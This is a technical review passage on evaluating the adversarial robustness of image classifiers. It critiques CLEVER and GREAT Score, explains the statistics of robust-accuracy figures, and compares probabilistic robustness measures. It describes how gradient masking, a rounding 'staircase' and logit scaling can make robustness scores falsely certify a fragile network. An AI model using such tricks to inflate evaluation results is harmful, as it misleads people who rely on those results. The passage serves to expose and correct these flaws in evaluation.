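On the digit networks, plain sampling underestimated L by 42%, and fitting a distribution reduced the error only to 37%. An estimate that low makes the score 1.6 times the distance that the theorem supports. On the synthetic data the estimate of L was too high, so a user cannot apply a fixed correction. FastLip's bounds are looser but never overstate robustness, and on the digit networks it took 0.002 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for CLEVER.

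For larger networks nobody knows the true L, but attacks can still reveal scores that are too high. Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change, on 100 ImageNet images. When the attack targeted the least likely label, the score exceeded the size of a successful attack on 25% of images for Inception-v3 and 4% for each of two other networks. These scores are wrong, since a lower bound cannot exceed the size of a known adversarial example. Weng and colleagues describe the differences on Inception-v3 as fairly small.

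The gap was large on a simple CIFAR-10 network, where attacks aimed at the second most likely label succeeded at an average distance of 0.262, but the average score for the same images and labels was 0.599.

Webb and colleagues object that CLEVER's lower bound is often higher than a known upper bound. That is fair for Inception-v3 with Euclidean distances. But when distance is measured as the largest change to any one pixel, no CLEVER score on the three ImageNet networks exceeded the upper bound set by the attack.

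### The staircase

These errors arose on networks that nobody had designed to fool the score. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how to make CLEVER fail completely. Take a fragile network g and round every pixel value before it reaches the network:

f(x) = g(h(x)), where h(x) = ceil(255x)/255.

The function h is a staircase with 255 steps. It is flat except at the jumps, and a random sample has zero probability of landing on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, the estimate of L is zero, and the score rises to its cap, R.

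The network is no more robust than before. Ordinary image files already store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so this rounding leaves them unchanged, including the adversarial ones, and any image file that fools g also fools f.

CLEVER's theorem requires a function without jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep, narrow ramp, which satisfies the theorem's conditions. If the ramps take up a trillionth of each step, there is a 99.8% probability that all 512,000 samples for a CIFAR-10 image miss every ramp. The true L is now about a trillion times that of g, so the theorem guarantees a distance of practically zero, while CLEVER's estimate is still the maximum.

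Gradient masking, which makes attacks fail and inflates robust accuracy, also affects CLEVER scores. CLEVER was meant to avoid depending on attacks, but it relies on the same gradients.

Finite-precision arithmetic can cause masking by accident. Computers round numbers to a fixed number of bits, so every function they compute is either constant or changes in steps. Strictly speaking, no network running on a computer meets the theorem's conditions. This is often harmless, because software calculates gradients from formulas instead of measuring the steps. But the results of those formulas can also round to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid unit, which squeezes its input into the range 0 to 1, outputs exactly 1 for an input of 20. The usual formula for its slope, output × (1 − output), then gives exactly 0.

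Goodfellow also objects that CLEVER, which estimates a bound without proving one, fails silently. A user who gets a high score has no warning when the method does not apply, and cannot tell a robust model from one whose gradients have vanished.

### What the reply repairs

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives three answers. CLEVER uses the network's scores before the final conversion to probabilities, so saturation in that last layer doesn't affect it. It also samples many points, so some are likely to fall outside a small region of masked gradients. Finally, designers who put a staircase function in front of the network know it is there and can work around it.

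The workaround is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed for attacks. It applies the rounding when running the network but leaves it out when calculating gradients. Weng and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two kinds of preprocessing, one that reduced each colour value from eight bits to three and one that applied JPEG compression. With BPDA, the average scores were 19% to 28% lower than without preprocessing, so neither kind of masking raised the score.

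This deals with the staircase when the evaluator knows about it, and Goodfellow had already noted that such a user can remove the staircase. The same approach does not help with masking that arises inside a network during training, where there is no separate step to bypass. The first answer covers only the last layer, and a sigmoid unit deeper in the network can still saturate. The second fails whenever the masking covers the whole neighbourhood, as the staircase does.

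Weng and colleagues also describe Goodfellow's concern as being about black-box attacks, which estimate gradients by making small changes to the input. But the staircase's exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, so full access to the network does not help unless the evaluator replaces that gradient.

The theorem also no longer justifies the score when BPDA is used. Reducing eight bits to three turns a brightness of 31 into 0 but leaves 32 unchanged, so an attacker who changes a pixel by one level can change the network's input by 32 levels. Even if we knew the network's largest gradient exactly, dividing the margin by it would not give a safe distance for the original photograph.

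The same paper introduces a second-order score, which uses the gradient at the image itself and the largest curvature nearby. It still estimates that curvature by sampling, so it has the same weakness.

### Scores that use confidence instead of gradients

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, avoid gradients altogether. They generate images with a generative model, run the classifier once on each, and average

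√(π/2) × max( probability of the correct label − highest probability of a wrong label, 0 ).

They describe the result as a certified lower bound on the average minimum distortion, measured by Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10, computing it was up to 2,000 times as fast as running AutoAttack.

The certificate does not hold. Multiplying all of a network's label scores by 1,000 before converting them to probabilities leaves every predicted label unchanged, so the minimum distortion of every image also stays the same. But the network now gives almost 100% confidence to nearly every prediction, and the robustness score for each correctly classified image rises to about √(π/2), or 1.25. If the theorem were true, the average minimum distortion of correctly classified images would be at least about 1.25 for any network. But Weng and colleagues had already successfully attacked an ordinary seven-layer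 CIFAR-10 network at an average distance of 0.195. The multiplication does not change the CLEVER score, because it increases the margin and the gradient by the same factor.

The error in the proof is that the noise enters through the random vector z, which the generative model turns into an image G(z), while an attacker changes the finished image. The proof relies on a lemma showing that a function's average over Gaussian noise changes slowly as z shifts. The lemma does not limit how quickly the classifier's output changes when the image itself is altered.

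Li and colleagues' experiments could not easily have revealed this because they covered 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and excluded those with zero robust accuracy, which are the most likely to be both confident and fragile. Even among the 17, a model with 72.9% robust accuracy scored 0.569, while one with 74.5% scored 0.124. Li and colleagues also tried four ways of rescaling the outputs, none of which changes a predicted label. At the best setting of each, the score's rank correlation with RobustBench ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. The 0.90 came from a version tuned to agree with the results of an attack, so it was no longer independent of attacks.

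They also scored six online services that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using only the probabilities the services returned. A service could raise its score in such an audit by reporting higher confidence, without changing any of its decisions.

Some defences alter outputs in a similar way. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) suggests that one existing defence puts all confidence on a single label for some inputs, which makes the gradient nearly zero. GREAT Score would give such an output the maximum score if the label were correct.

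*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) splits GREAT Score by class and finds that "cat" was the most vulnerable class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models tested. The split is exact, but the class scores rely on the same faulty certificate. To avoid using attacks, the paper chooses the rescaling that best matches the models' accuracy on unchanged images. This gave a rank correlation of 0.871 with RobustBench across 17 models, all of them robust. Outside that group, accuracy can be a misleading guide to robustness. For example, PRBench's standard ResNet-18 was more accurate on unchanged images than the adversarially trained one but far less robust.

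Other recent scores do not use a safe distance. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, propose a "neuron cover change rate" and suggest that it can also detect adversarial examples, which they describe as always less robust. An attacker who knows the score can look for an adversarial example that scores well, and Weng and colleagues cite earlier work in which the Carlini–Wagner attack bypassed ten detection methods. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) uses uniform random sampling to score networks that work on graphs and offers the score as a "security checkpoint" against unknown attacks, but an average over random changes cannot provide that protection, for the same reason that PR cannot.

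### The test a score has to pass

To support a worst-case claim, a score has to satisfy

score(x) ≤ r(x),

where r(x) is the minimum distortion, for every model that the method accepts. This requires a proof, or a statistical argument with a known error rate, and it has to cover the whole system, including any preprocessing. A method may refuse a model that does not meet its conditions, but it must not return a high score for one.

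Gradient-based methods can give a guarantee if they use an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L. *LipBaB* (2021) starts with such a bound and lowers it by dividing the neighbourhood into smaller regions. For a network with three hidden layers of 30 units, it computed a first bound of 140 in 0.2 seconds and the exact value of 19.5 in 79 seconds. Stopping at the first bound would certify only about a seventh of the distance that the exact value supports, but the certificate would still be true, rounding errors aside. However, these networks are tiny compared with those that CLEVER can score.

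An attack can disprove an estimated robustness score by finding a smaller change that fools the model, but failing to find one does not prove the score correct. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several attacks that each look for the smallest successful change, which gives a demanding comparison for each image. If a method's score for even one image is larger than the smallest successful change found, the method does not give a lower bound.

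The choice of models matters as much as the choice of attacks. An evaluator should include an undefended network, a copy with a staircase function applied to its input, and a copy with its label scores multiplied by 1,000. An adversarial image file that fools the first will also fool the other two. CLEVER without BPDA fails on the second model, and GREAT Score fails on the third.

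## How uncertain is a reported robust accuracy figure?

In PRBench, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of 46.34% under AutoAttack. Two kinds of error can separate this figure from the network's true robust accuracy on images of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues tested 10,000 images, and a different 10,000 would have given a slightly different result. This sampling error can go in either direction, and a standard formula gives its likely size. AutoAttack may also have missed some adversarial examples. This attack error can only make the figure too high, since adding a stronger attack can lower robust accuracy but never raise it. We can write

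reported figure = true robust accuracy + sampling error + attack error, with attack error ≥ 0.

A confidence interval covers the sampling error but not the attack error.

### Sampling error

If the N test images are independent random draws, and the network stays correct under attack on a share p of them, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/N ).

For a robust accuracy of 46.34%, the 95% margin of error is ±1.0 percentage point with 10,000 images, ±3.1 with 1,000 and ±9.8 with 100. Strong attacks are slow, so evaluators often use a small sample. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model, which gives a margin of about three points for any figure near 50%.

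For the ResNet-18, the interval runs from 45.4% to 47.3%. We can be fairly confident that true robust accuracy is below 47.3%, but it could be far below 45.4% if AutoAttack missed many errors.

The formula also assumes that the test images are a random sample of the inputs that matter. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses difficult images instead. Its audit takes training images that a reference model places near a decision boundary, replaces each label with the model's second-ranked label, and trains a new network on the result. It then searches for a change of at most 8/255 that restores the original label. When the new network was adversarially trained, the search succeeded on 91.10% of the relabelled images that the network had learned, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images. This shows that a network with a respectable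 average can be extremely fragile on a selected group of inputs. The 91.10% does not estimate the failure rate in use, because these images carry wrong labels and were chosen for being near a boundary.

### Comparing two models on the same images

Two networks tested on the same images tend to fail on many of the same ones. This shared difficulty cancels out when we compare them, so their separate margins can be a poor guide to the uncertainty of the difference. What matters is the set of images on which they disagree. Let b be the number of images that only network A gets right under attack, and c the number that only network B gets right. Then

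difference in robust accuracy = (b − c)/N

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)²/(b + c).

If the two networks were equally robust, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time.

Suppose network A has a robust accuracy of 50% and network B 47% on the same 1,000 images, a gap of 30 images. Each figure has a margin of about three points, so the two intervals overlap. If the networks disagree on only 100 images, McNemar's statistic is 30²/100 = 9, and the gap is significant. If they disagree on 400 images, it is 2.25, and the gap could easily be chance. The two robust accuracies are the same in both cases, so a reader who has only those figures cannot run the test.

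When a study compares many models, some gaps will look significant by chance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) ran McNemar's test on 45 pairs of models and lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0011 to account for the number of comparisons.

### Attack error

Zhang and colleagues attacked each network in several ways, which makes attack error visible. The table below shows robust accuracy for six ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. MART, ALP, CLP and TRADES are variants of adversarial training that also penalise differences between the network's outputs for clean and altered images. CVaR trains on the worst of several random changes instead.

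| Training | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 54.83% | 53.84% | 49.63% | 46.94% |
| ALP | 54.41% | 54.08% | 50.72% | 48.41% |
| CLP | 54.12% | 53.34% | 51.05% | 49.05% |
| TRADES | 54.09% | 53.15% | 50.84% | 48.99% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 50.86% | 49.46% | 49.18% | 46.34% |
| CVaR | 41.79% | 33.45% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MART has the highest robust accuracy under 10 steps of PGD, ALP under 20 steps, and CLP under the other two attacks. Under AutoAttack, MART ranks below ALP, CLP and TRADES.

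Sampling error does not readily explain MART's fall. Under AutoAttack, MART classifies 205 fewer images correctly than TRADES, a difference that is significant at the 5% level however the two networks' failures overlap. The gap between TRADES and CLP is only six images. By the exact version of McNemar's test, that gap would be significant only if the two networks' results differed on those six images and no others, which is unlikely. The 58-image gap between ALP and TRADES is significant if their results differ on fewer than about 876 images, but the published totals are not enough to determine whether they do.

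The CVaR row shows how badly a confidence interval can mislead. Accuracy is 41.79% under ten steps of PGD, with a 95% interval from 40.8% to 42.8%, but zero under AutoAttack. The interval is valid for ten steps of PGD, but an attacker can use a different attack.

We also cannot correct for weak attacks by subtracting a standard amount, because the drop varies between models. When AutoAttack replaces ten-step PGD, robust accuracy falls by 7.9 points for MART, by 4.5 points for the PGD-trained network, and to zero for CVaR.

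Published papers often used to overstate robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and ran it on 49 networks from earlier papers on defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one network. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 networks, including eight for which it was more than 30.

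AutoAttack's accuracy estimates are not final either, because other attacks can outperform it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the RobustBench leaderboard shows the best known accuracy estimate for each defence beside the AutoAttack figure. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a newer attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

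Only a certificate limits attack error. One of Croce and Hein's networks, a handwritten-digit classifier, had a robust accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack and a verified lower bound of 93.32%. Attack error on those images is therefore at most 0.64 points, though few networks have bounds this close together. With a sampling margin added at each end, true robust accuracy is between about 92.8% and 94.4%.

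### Steps, losses and restarts

An attack's strength depends on its settings. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) complain in *RoBIC* that researchers rarely report these settings in their papers. For PGD, the main ones are the step size, the number of steps, the number of restarts, and the loss to be increased.

Doubling the number of steps is an easy way to check whether an attack has run long enough. In the PRBench table, going from ten steps to 20 lowers the CVaR network's robust accuracy by 8.3 points, so the shorter attack had clearly stopped too early. A small drop is much less informative. ALP's robust accuracy fell by only 0.3 points when the steps doubled, but AutoAttack lowered it by another 5.7.

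Croce and Hein explain that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength because, with a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few steps and further steps achieve little. Their version of PGD starts with large steps to explore the perturbation set. It halves the step size when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best point it has found.

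The choice of loss made a bigger difference than the step rule. Across 43 networks, the best ordinary PGD attack with cross-entropy loss gave an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. The new step rule lowered this to 54.00%. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on ratios of label scores lowered it to 48.53%.

A cross-entropy attack can make a network look more robust than it is. One network classified 81.30% of unchanged images correctly. The cross-entropy attack reduced this only to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. The network's label scores were so large that almost every component of the gradient rounded to zero. Dividing the scores by a constant made an ordinary PGD attack far more effective.

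PGD often begins at a random point in the perturbation set, and restarts help because a search that gets stuck from one point may succeed from another. The only published figure that AutoAttack failed to lower came from an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that random starting points use computation inefficiently because they ignore the model. In its analysis, an attack with 50 restarts of 30 steps runs 1,500 steps on every image, easy or hard.

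### Worst result per image or average over runs

Once an evaluator has several runs, there are two very different ways to combine them. Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the network stays correct on image i in run j, and 0 if the attack succeeds. With J runs,

worst case per image = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

average over runs = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/J) Σⱼ cᵢⱼ.

Robust accuracy requires the worst case per image, since one success is enough.

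In an invented test of 1,000 images, the attack always succeeds on 400, and 500 have no adversarial example. Each of the other 100 has one, but each run has only a 30% chance of finding it. A single run gives a robust accuracy of about 57%, while the true figure for these images is 50%. Repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, so an average of ten runs looks very precise, but it is still about 57%. If the evaluator instead counts an image as broken when any of the ten runs succeeds, the result is about 50.3%.

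Picking the lowest of many measurements does not bias the result downwards here, as it normally would with noisy measurements, because each successful attack is a confirmed error. This holds only if the classifier always gives the same answer for the same input, so a classifier with random outputs needs different treatment.

Results from different attacks should also be combined by taking the worst case for each image. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested, the four attacks in AutoAttack left robust accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%. The average is 47.03%, but only 29.35% of images withstood all four attacks. This is lower than the 31.19% left by the strongest single attack, because the other attacks broke 184 images that it had missed. The network's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 58.6%.

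Agreement between runs is not evidence of a strong attack. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) repeats an attack with three random seeds on eleven image networks. The standard deviation of accuracy is at most 1.2 points for any one network and 0.3 points for the average of all eleven. The results are repeatable, but all three runs could be missing the same errors.

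### Retraining with a new seed

Training also involves chance, since the random seed affects the network's starting parameters and the order of the training images. A manufacturer that has tested the exact network it will install can ignore this variation, but if it retrains the network, it has to test the new one. A claim that one training method is better than another requires several training runs.

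For adversarial training, the spread in robust accuracy across runs is often below one point. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.15 points over five training runs. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs, under an attack that changes only a few pixels. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) reports a robust accuracy of 43.1 ± 0.61% for one method over four runs.

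That last figure is a standard deviation, though readers can easily mistake it for a confidence interval. With only four runs, the 95% interval for the method's average is wider, at about ±1.0. Three runs leave even more uncertainty. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares the ordinary accuracy of two versions of a system over three training seeds and finds an average difference of 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.62 to 0.82.

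The choice of random seed can also reverse a ranking. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two defences against harmful fine-tuning. The defence that did better with the seed used for the main results did worse with both additional seeds.

A new seed can change attack error as well as robustness. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, and changed nothing but the seed. Here are two of the results:

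| Training run | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network is about ten points worse, although it looks about four points better when tested with PGD alone. Li and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to gradient masking. Square Attack uses the network's label scores but not its gradients, so it would not normally beat PGD by a wide margin. When it does, the gradients are probably misleading PGD.

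One study counted a training run as unstable if Square Attack lowered accuracy by at least eight points more than PGD did. Seven of ten runs were unstable at the default settings, but none were when the weight on the robustness part of the loss was doubled. A developer who trains several networks and keeps the one with the best accuracy under PGD may therefore be selecting for gradient masking.

Certified figures can vary much more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, stopping each once it reached 99.4% accuracy. They tried to certify each network on the same 100 images. At a radius of 0.007, they could certify an average of 54.3% of the images per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks, compared with 0.057 points for ordinary accuracy.

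The spread of 28.9 points is too large to come from using only 100 images, which could produce a standard deviation of about five points at most. But the choice of radius exaggerates it, because the average certified share falls from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. The spread therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 in the networks' certified radii, about a seventh of the radius tested. Part of the variation may also come from how easy each network is to verify.

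The same experiment on detecting frost in photographs of Mars gave standard deviations of 4.9 to 11.8 points. Most were close to the five points that 100 images could produce by chance. This may be why a network's result on one half of the images poorly predicted its result on the other half, with correlations as low as 0.31, compared with at least 0.966 for the digits.

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness, and none gave a confidence interval. They conclude that such improvements are probably unconvincing. Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because ordinarily trained networks may vary more than networks trained for certification. Their advice to report the uncertainty is still sound.

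### Changing the perturbation set

The comparisons so far have all kept the perturbation set fixed. Talluri tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, most of them among its strongest, with Auto-ART, a tool that measures the size of a change in several ways. These include the largest change to one pixel value, the Euclidean length, and the sum of all the changes. Compared with the usual figure, which is based on the largest change, robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over the measures and 23.5 points lower under the worst one. The gap between the average and the worst case is therefore 11.2 points, though the paper's abstract mistakenly gives it as 23.5.

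The original figures remain correct for changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value. The 23.5-point drop comes from a different perturbation set, and a higher limit on the size of those changes would make it larger. Talluri's limits on the sum of all changes range from 1 to 10, and there is no obvious reason to treat any of them as equivalent to 8/255 per pixel value.

The worst case here is the minimum over the measures. If Talluri took this minimum after averaging over images, an attacker who could choose the type of change separately for each image would do at least as well, and probably better. The sum of changes was also tested with only one attack, which leaves more room for attack error than AutoAttack's four.

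Auto-ART screens for gradient masking before it runs the computationally intensive attacks. One of the signs it checks for is an average gradient above 0.1. That check would miss the staircase network from the previous section, whose gradient is zero. Talluri reports that the complete screen detected 11 of 12 known cases (92%), with a 95% interval of 64% to 100%.

### What a reported figure should include

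A reader needs the following to judge a robust accuracy figure:

- The number of test images, how the evaluators chose them, whether images that the network mislabels before any change count as failures, and the 95% interval for sampling error.
- The perturbation set, including the scale of the pixel values. Maho and colleagues point out that some models rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 and others from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.03 is twice as large in the first case. They also want attackers' images rounded to whole pixel levels, as in a real image file.
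- Every attack, with its version, loss, step size, number of steps, restarts and seeds, and a statement that the figure takes the worst result for each image.
- Evidence about attack error: the effect of more steps and restarts, the result of an attack that does not use gradients, and a certified lower bound if there is one.
- Whether the figure describes one trained network or a training method. For a method, the report should give the result of every training run and say whether "±" means a standard deviation or a confidence interval.
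- The outcome for each image, so that others can run a paired comparison or add the successes of a new attack.
- The date of the evaluation, since later attacks may lower the figure.

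## Is there a useful measure between the average case and the worst case?

Worst-case robustness can depend on a single bad change among billions, while probabilistic robustness (PR) is barely affected by it. In *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), Rice, Bair and colleagues argue that people probably want a measure between the two. There are several proposals for such a measure.

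### The proposals on one list of losses

Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "stop" and "speed limit", and only ten changes to a photograph are possible, all equally likely. The changes lie in a row, so neighbouring ones give similar photographs. Their losses, in order, are

0.1, 0.1, 4.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 1.0, 1.2, 1.0, 0.1.

With cross-entropy loss, a two-label classifier errs when the loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Four of the changes therefore cause an error, so PR is 60%. One of the four is isolated and has a loss of 4.0, and the other three are neighbours with losses of about 1.

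Rice and colleagues replace the largest loss with a q-norm:

‖L‖_q = ( E[ L(x + δ, y)^q ] )^(1/q).

With q = 1, the norm is the average loss, 0.8. Raising q gives large losses more weight, and the norm approaches the maximum loss, 4.0. It is 1.40 for q = 2, 3.18 for q = 10 and 3.91 for q = 100.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, ignore the worst fraction ρ of the changes. Their measure, which finance calls value at risk, is

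VaR(ρ) = the smallest u for which Pr[ L(x + δ, y) > u ] ≤ ρ.

With ρ = 0.2, we discard the two largest losses, 4.0 and 1.2, so the largest remaining loss is 1.0. If we count errors instead of losses, a photograph passes when at most a fraction ρ of changes cause an error, which is the condition used in ProbAcc(ρ).

Value at risk is hard to minimise, so Robey and colleagues train with conditional value at risk:

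CVaR(ρ) = min over α of { α + E[ max(L − α, 0) ] / ρ }.

For this list, CVaR is the average of the two worst losses, (4.0 + 1.2)/2 = 2.6. The training method therefore concentrates on the losses that the measure leaves out. This works because CVaR is never smaller than value at risk, so lowering CVaR also limits value at risk.

AT-PR, a method from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (2025), modifies adversarial training. For each training image, it looks for the change δ that maximises

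k(δ) = the largest radius within which every input around x + δ is an error,

and trains on that altered image. Zhao describes this as looking for the widest peak in the loss instead of the tallest. In our list, AT-PR picks the change with a loss of 1.2, because both of its neighbours are errors too.

In the last column below, the classifier is far more confident in its isolated error, which raises the loss on that error from 4.0 to 40.

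| Measure | Original list | With 40 instead of 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 3.18 | 31.8 |
| Value at risk, ρ = 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.2 | 2.6 | 20.6 |
| Loss at AT-PR's chosen change | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Maximum loss | 4.0 | 40 |

The same four changes cause errors in both columns. When we apply the q-norm and CVaR to losses instead of errors, they can therefore rise about tenfold even though the classifier's decisions stay the same.

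### Why q and k are hard to interpret

Suppose the loss is M in one region of errors, which fills a share v of the perturbation set, and close to zero elsewhere. The q-norm of the loss is then about M × v^(1/q). If the region is half as wide as the perturbation set in each of d dimensions, v is 2^−d. With q = 1,000, the norm is 99.7% of the maximum in five dimensions but only 12% in 3,072.

Rice and colleagues' results show a similar difference. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and pixel changes of up to 0.03, the norm at q = 1,000 was 4.99, or 28% of the loss PGD found (18.14). For flips, rotations, scaling and cropping, which can be described with a few numbers, the norm at the same q was 87% of the largest loss found. The same q is therefore a much stricter standard for one perturbation set than for another. Robey and colleagues make the related objection that q has no clear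 relationship to how robust the resulting classifier is.

The norm is also hard to estimate. With 500 random pixel changes, plain sampling gave 1.22 at q = 1,000, which is practically the largest loss in the sample. Rice and colleagues got 4.99 by drawing changes from a distribution that increasingly favours high losses, using gradients to move between them, and taking the geometric mean of the losses. They treat the higher estimate as more accurate, which is plausible because plain sampling misses rare high losses, but their method does not bound the remaining error.

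AT-PR's radius k has a similar problem. A ball of radius k fills a fraction (k/γ)^d of a d-dimensional perturbation set of radius γ. For a CIFAR-10 image, a ball 99% as wide as the perturbation set fills about 4 × 10^−14 of it. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how common errors are from the widest all-error ball, unless it belongs to a much larger region of errors. Training against such balls may still help, but PRBench found that AT-PR's mean PR was about the same as that of ordinary adversarial training.

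### Images that are wrong from the start

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) point out in *It begins with a boundary* that the ignored fraction ρ can include the original photograph itself. If the classifier mislabels the photograph but gets nearly all noisy copies right, the photograph still counts as a success.

They checked whether this happens in practice by making 100 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image that a CVaR-trained network misclassified. For most of these images, the network also misclassified all 100 copies, but for some it classified nearly all of them correctly. Their remedy is to use the larger of CVaR and the loss on the unchanged image. In theory, this should eliminate such images, but they found no strong evidence that it made them rarer. They suggest this is because training estimates CVaR from a limited number of samples.

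Bungert and colleagues prove that no setting of ρ in the original objective gives ordinary training on unchanged images, although Robey and colleagues present ρ as a way to move between average-case and worst-case training. Robey and colleagues' statement that ρ = 0.5 recovers the average loss under symmetric noise also fails for our list. The ten changes are spread evenly, but value at risk at 0.5 is 0.2 and the average is 0.8. CVaR equals the average when ρ = 1, but that average is over noisy copies rather than the unchanged images.

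Images that the classifier gets wrong before any perturbation also affect the published scores. According to Zhang and colleagues, Robey and colleagues' code appears to include these images in ProbAcc. PRBench excludes them to avoid rewarding a "robustly wrong" classifier.

That reason does not fit the published formula, which compares each prediction with the true label. An image that stays wrong under noise counts as a failure, so including it lowers the score. Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for ProbAcc(0.01) are consistent with this. Dividing each by the network's accuracy on unchanged images gives roughly what PRBench's rule would produce:

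| Training | All test images | Correctly classified images only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.17% | about 83.9% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.32% | about 97.6% |
| CVaR | 88.55% | about 94.4% |

CVaR training is six points ahead of adversarial training by the first count and three points behind by the second. The first count is closer to a reliability figure because it includes every failure, while the second isolates the effect of the changes. Anyone making an assurance claim has to state which count it uses.

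### What these objectives can achieve in theory

Robey and colleagues analyse linear classifiers that separate two bell-shaped clouds of points. If we ignore any fixed fraction ρ of changes to the input, however small the fraction, the accuracy lost by making these classifiers robust shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, which does not happen if we count every change.

Robustness is so easy to achieve here because the requirement is weak. By their formula, the required distance between each point and the classifier's boundary is small and depends on ρ. In 3,072 dimensions, it is about 4% of the permitted radius for ρ = 0.01 and 11% for ρ of one in a billion. An attacker who can use the full radius can easily cover either distance.

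For some problems, probabilistic robustness takes no more data than ordinary learning. But Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, show that this is not true in general. For every ρ below 1, they construct a very simple set of classifiers from which no algorithm can reliably pick a good one, however much data it has. The set's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way, is at most one.

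The difficulty comes from the sharp threshold. In their construction, a fraction ρ of changes already causes errors, so a tiny additional region of errors turns a pass into a failure. A graded penalty avoids this:

penalty = min( (1 − PR)/ρ, 1 ).

Raman and colleagues show that any set of classifiers with a finite VC dimension is learnable under this penalty, although their bound on the data required grows roughly as 1/ρ². Bungert and colleagues prove that CVaR applied to errors gives exactly this penalty.

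Another of Raman and colleagues' theorems partly explains why adversarial training also improves PR. If an algorithm minimises worst-case error on enough training data, the share of new inputs that fail the ρ test will be at most slightly above the lowest worst-case error that any classifier in the set can achieve, for any noise distribution on the perturbation set. But if that lowest error is 50%, the theorem guarantees only that about half of all inputs will pass, far fewer than passed in PRBench. It also requires exact minimisation, which PGD does not provide.

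*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* offers a different kind of guarantee, a lower bound on PR. Its terms simplify to

PR ≥ 1 − (average loss under noise)/(smallest loss at which an error occurs).

For our list, this gives 1 − 0.8/1.0 = 20%, compared with a true PR of 60%. The method trains on adversarial examples but gives less weight to those with high losses. In the idealised version, these weights exactly cancel the bias towards harmful changes, so despite its name, the method minimises the average loss under noise.

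### Which of them can support a claim?

Ignoring a fraction ρ of the random changes gives the clearest claim, such as "for 88% of photographs, at least 99% of random changes leave the label correct." This measure is reasonable for accidental changes if the noise distribution is realistic and ρ is small enough for the application. A ρ of 0.01 is often too large. For a fleet that makes 10 million classifications a day, it would allow up to 100,000 failures a day on photographs that pass the test.

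The usual test is also imprecise. Robey and colleagues draw 100 changes per image, so an image passes at ρ = 0.01 if at most one causes an error. An image with a true failure probability of 3% would pass 19% of the time.

The claim gives little assurance against an attacker, who will look for the perturbations that the measure ignores. Robey and colleagues' CVaR-trained CIFAR-10 network scored 88.55% on ProbAcc(0.01), but its accuracy under a PGD attack was 0.71%.

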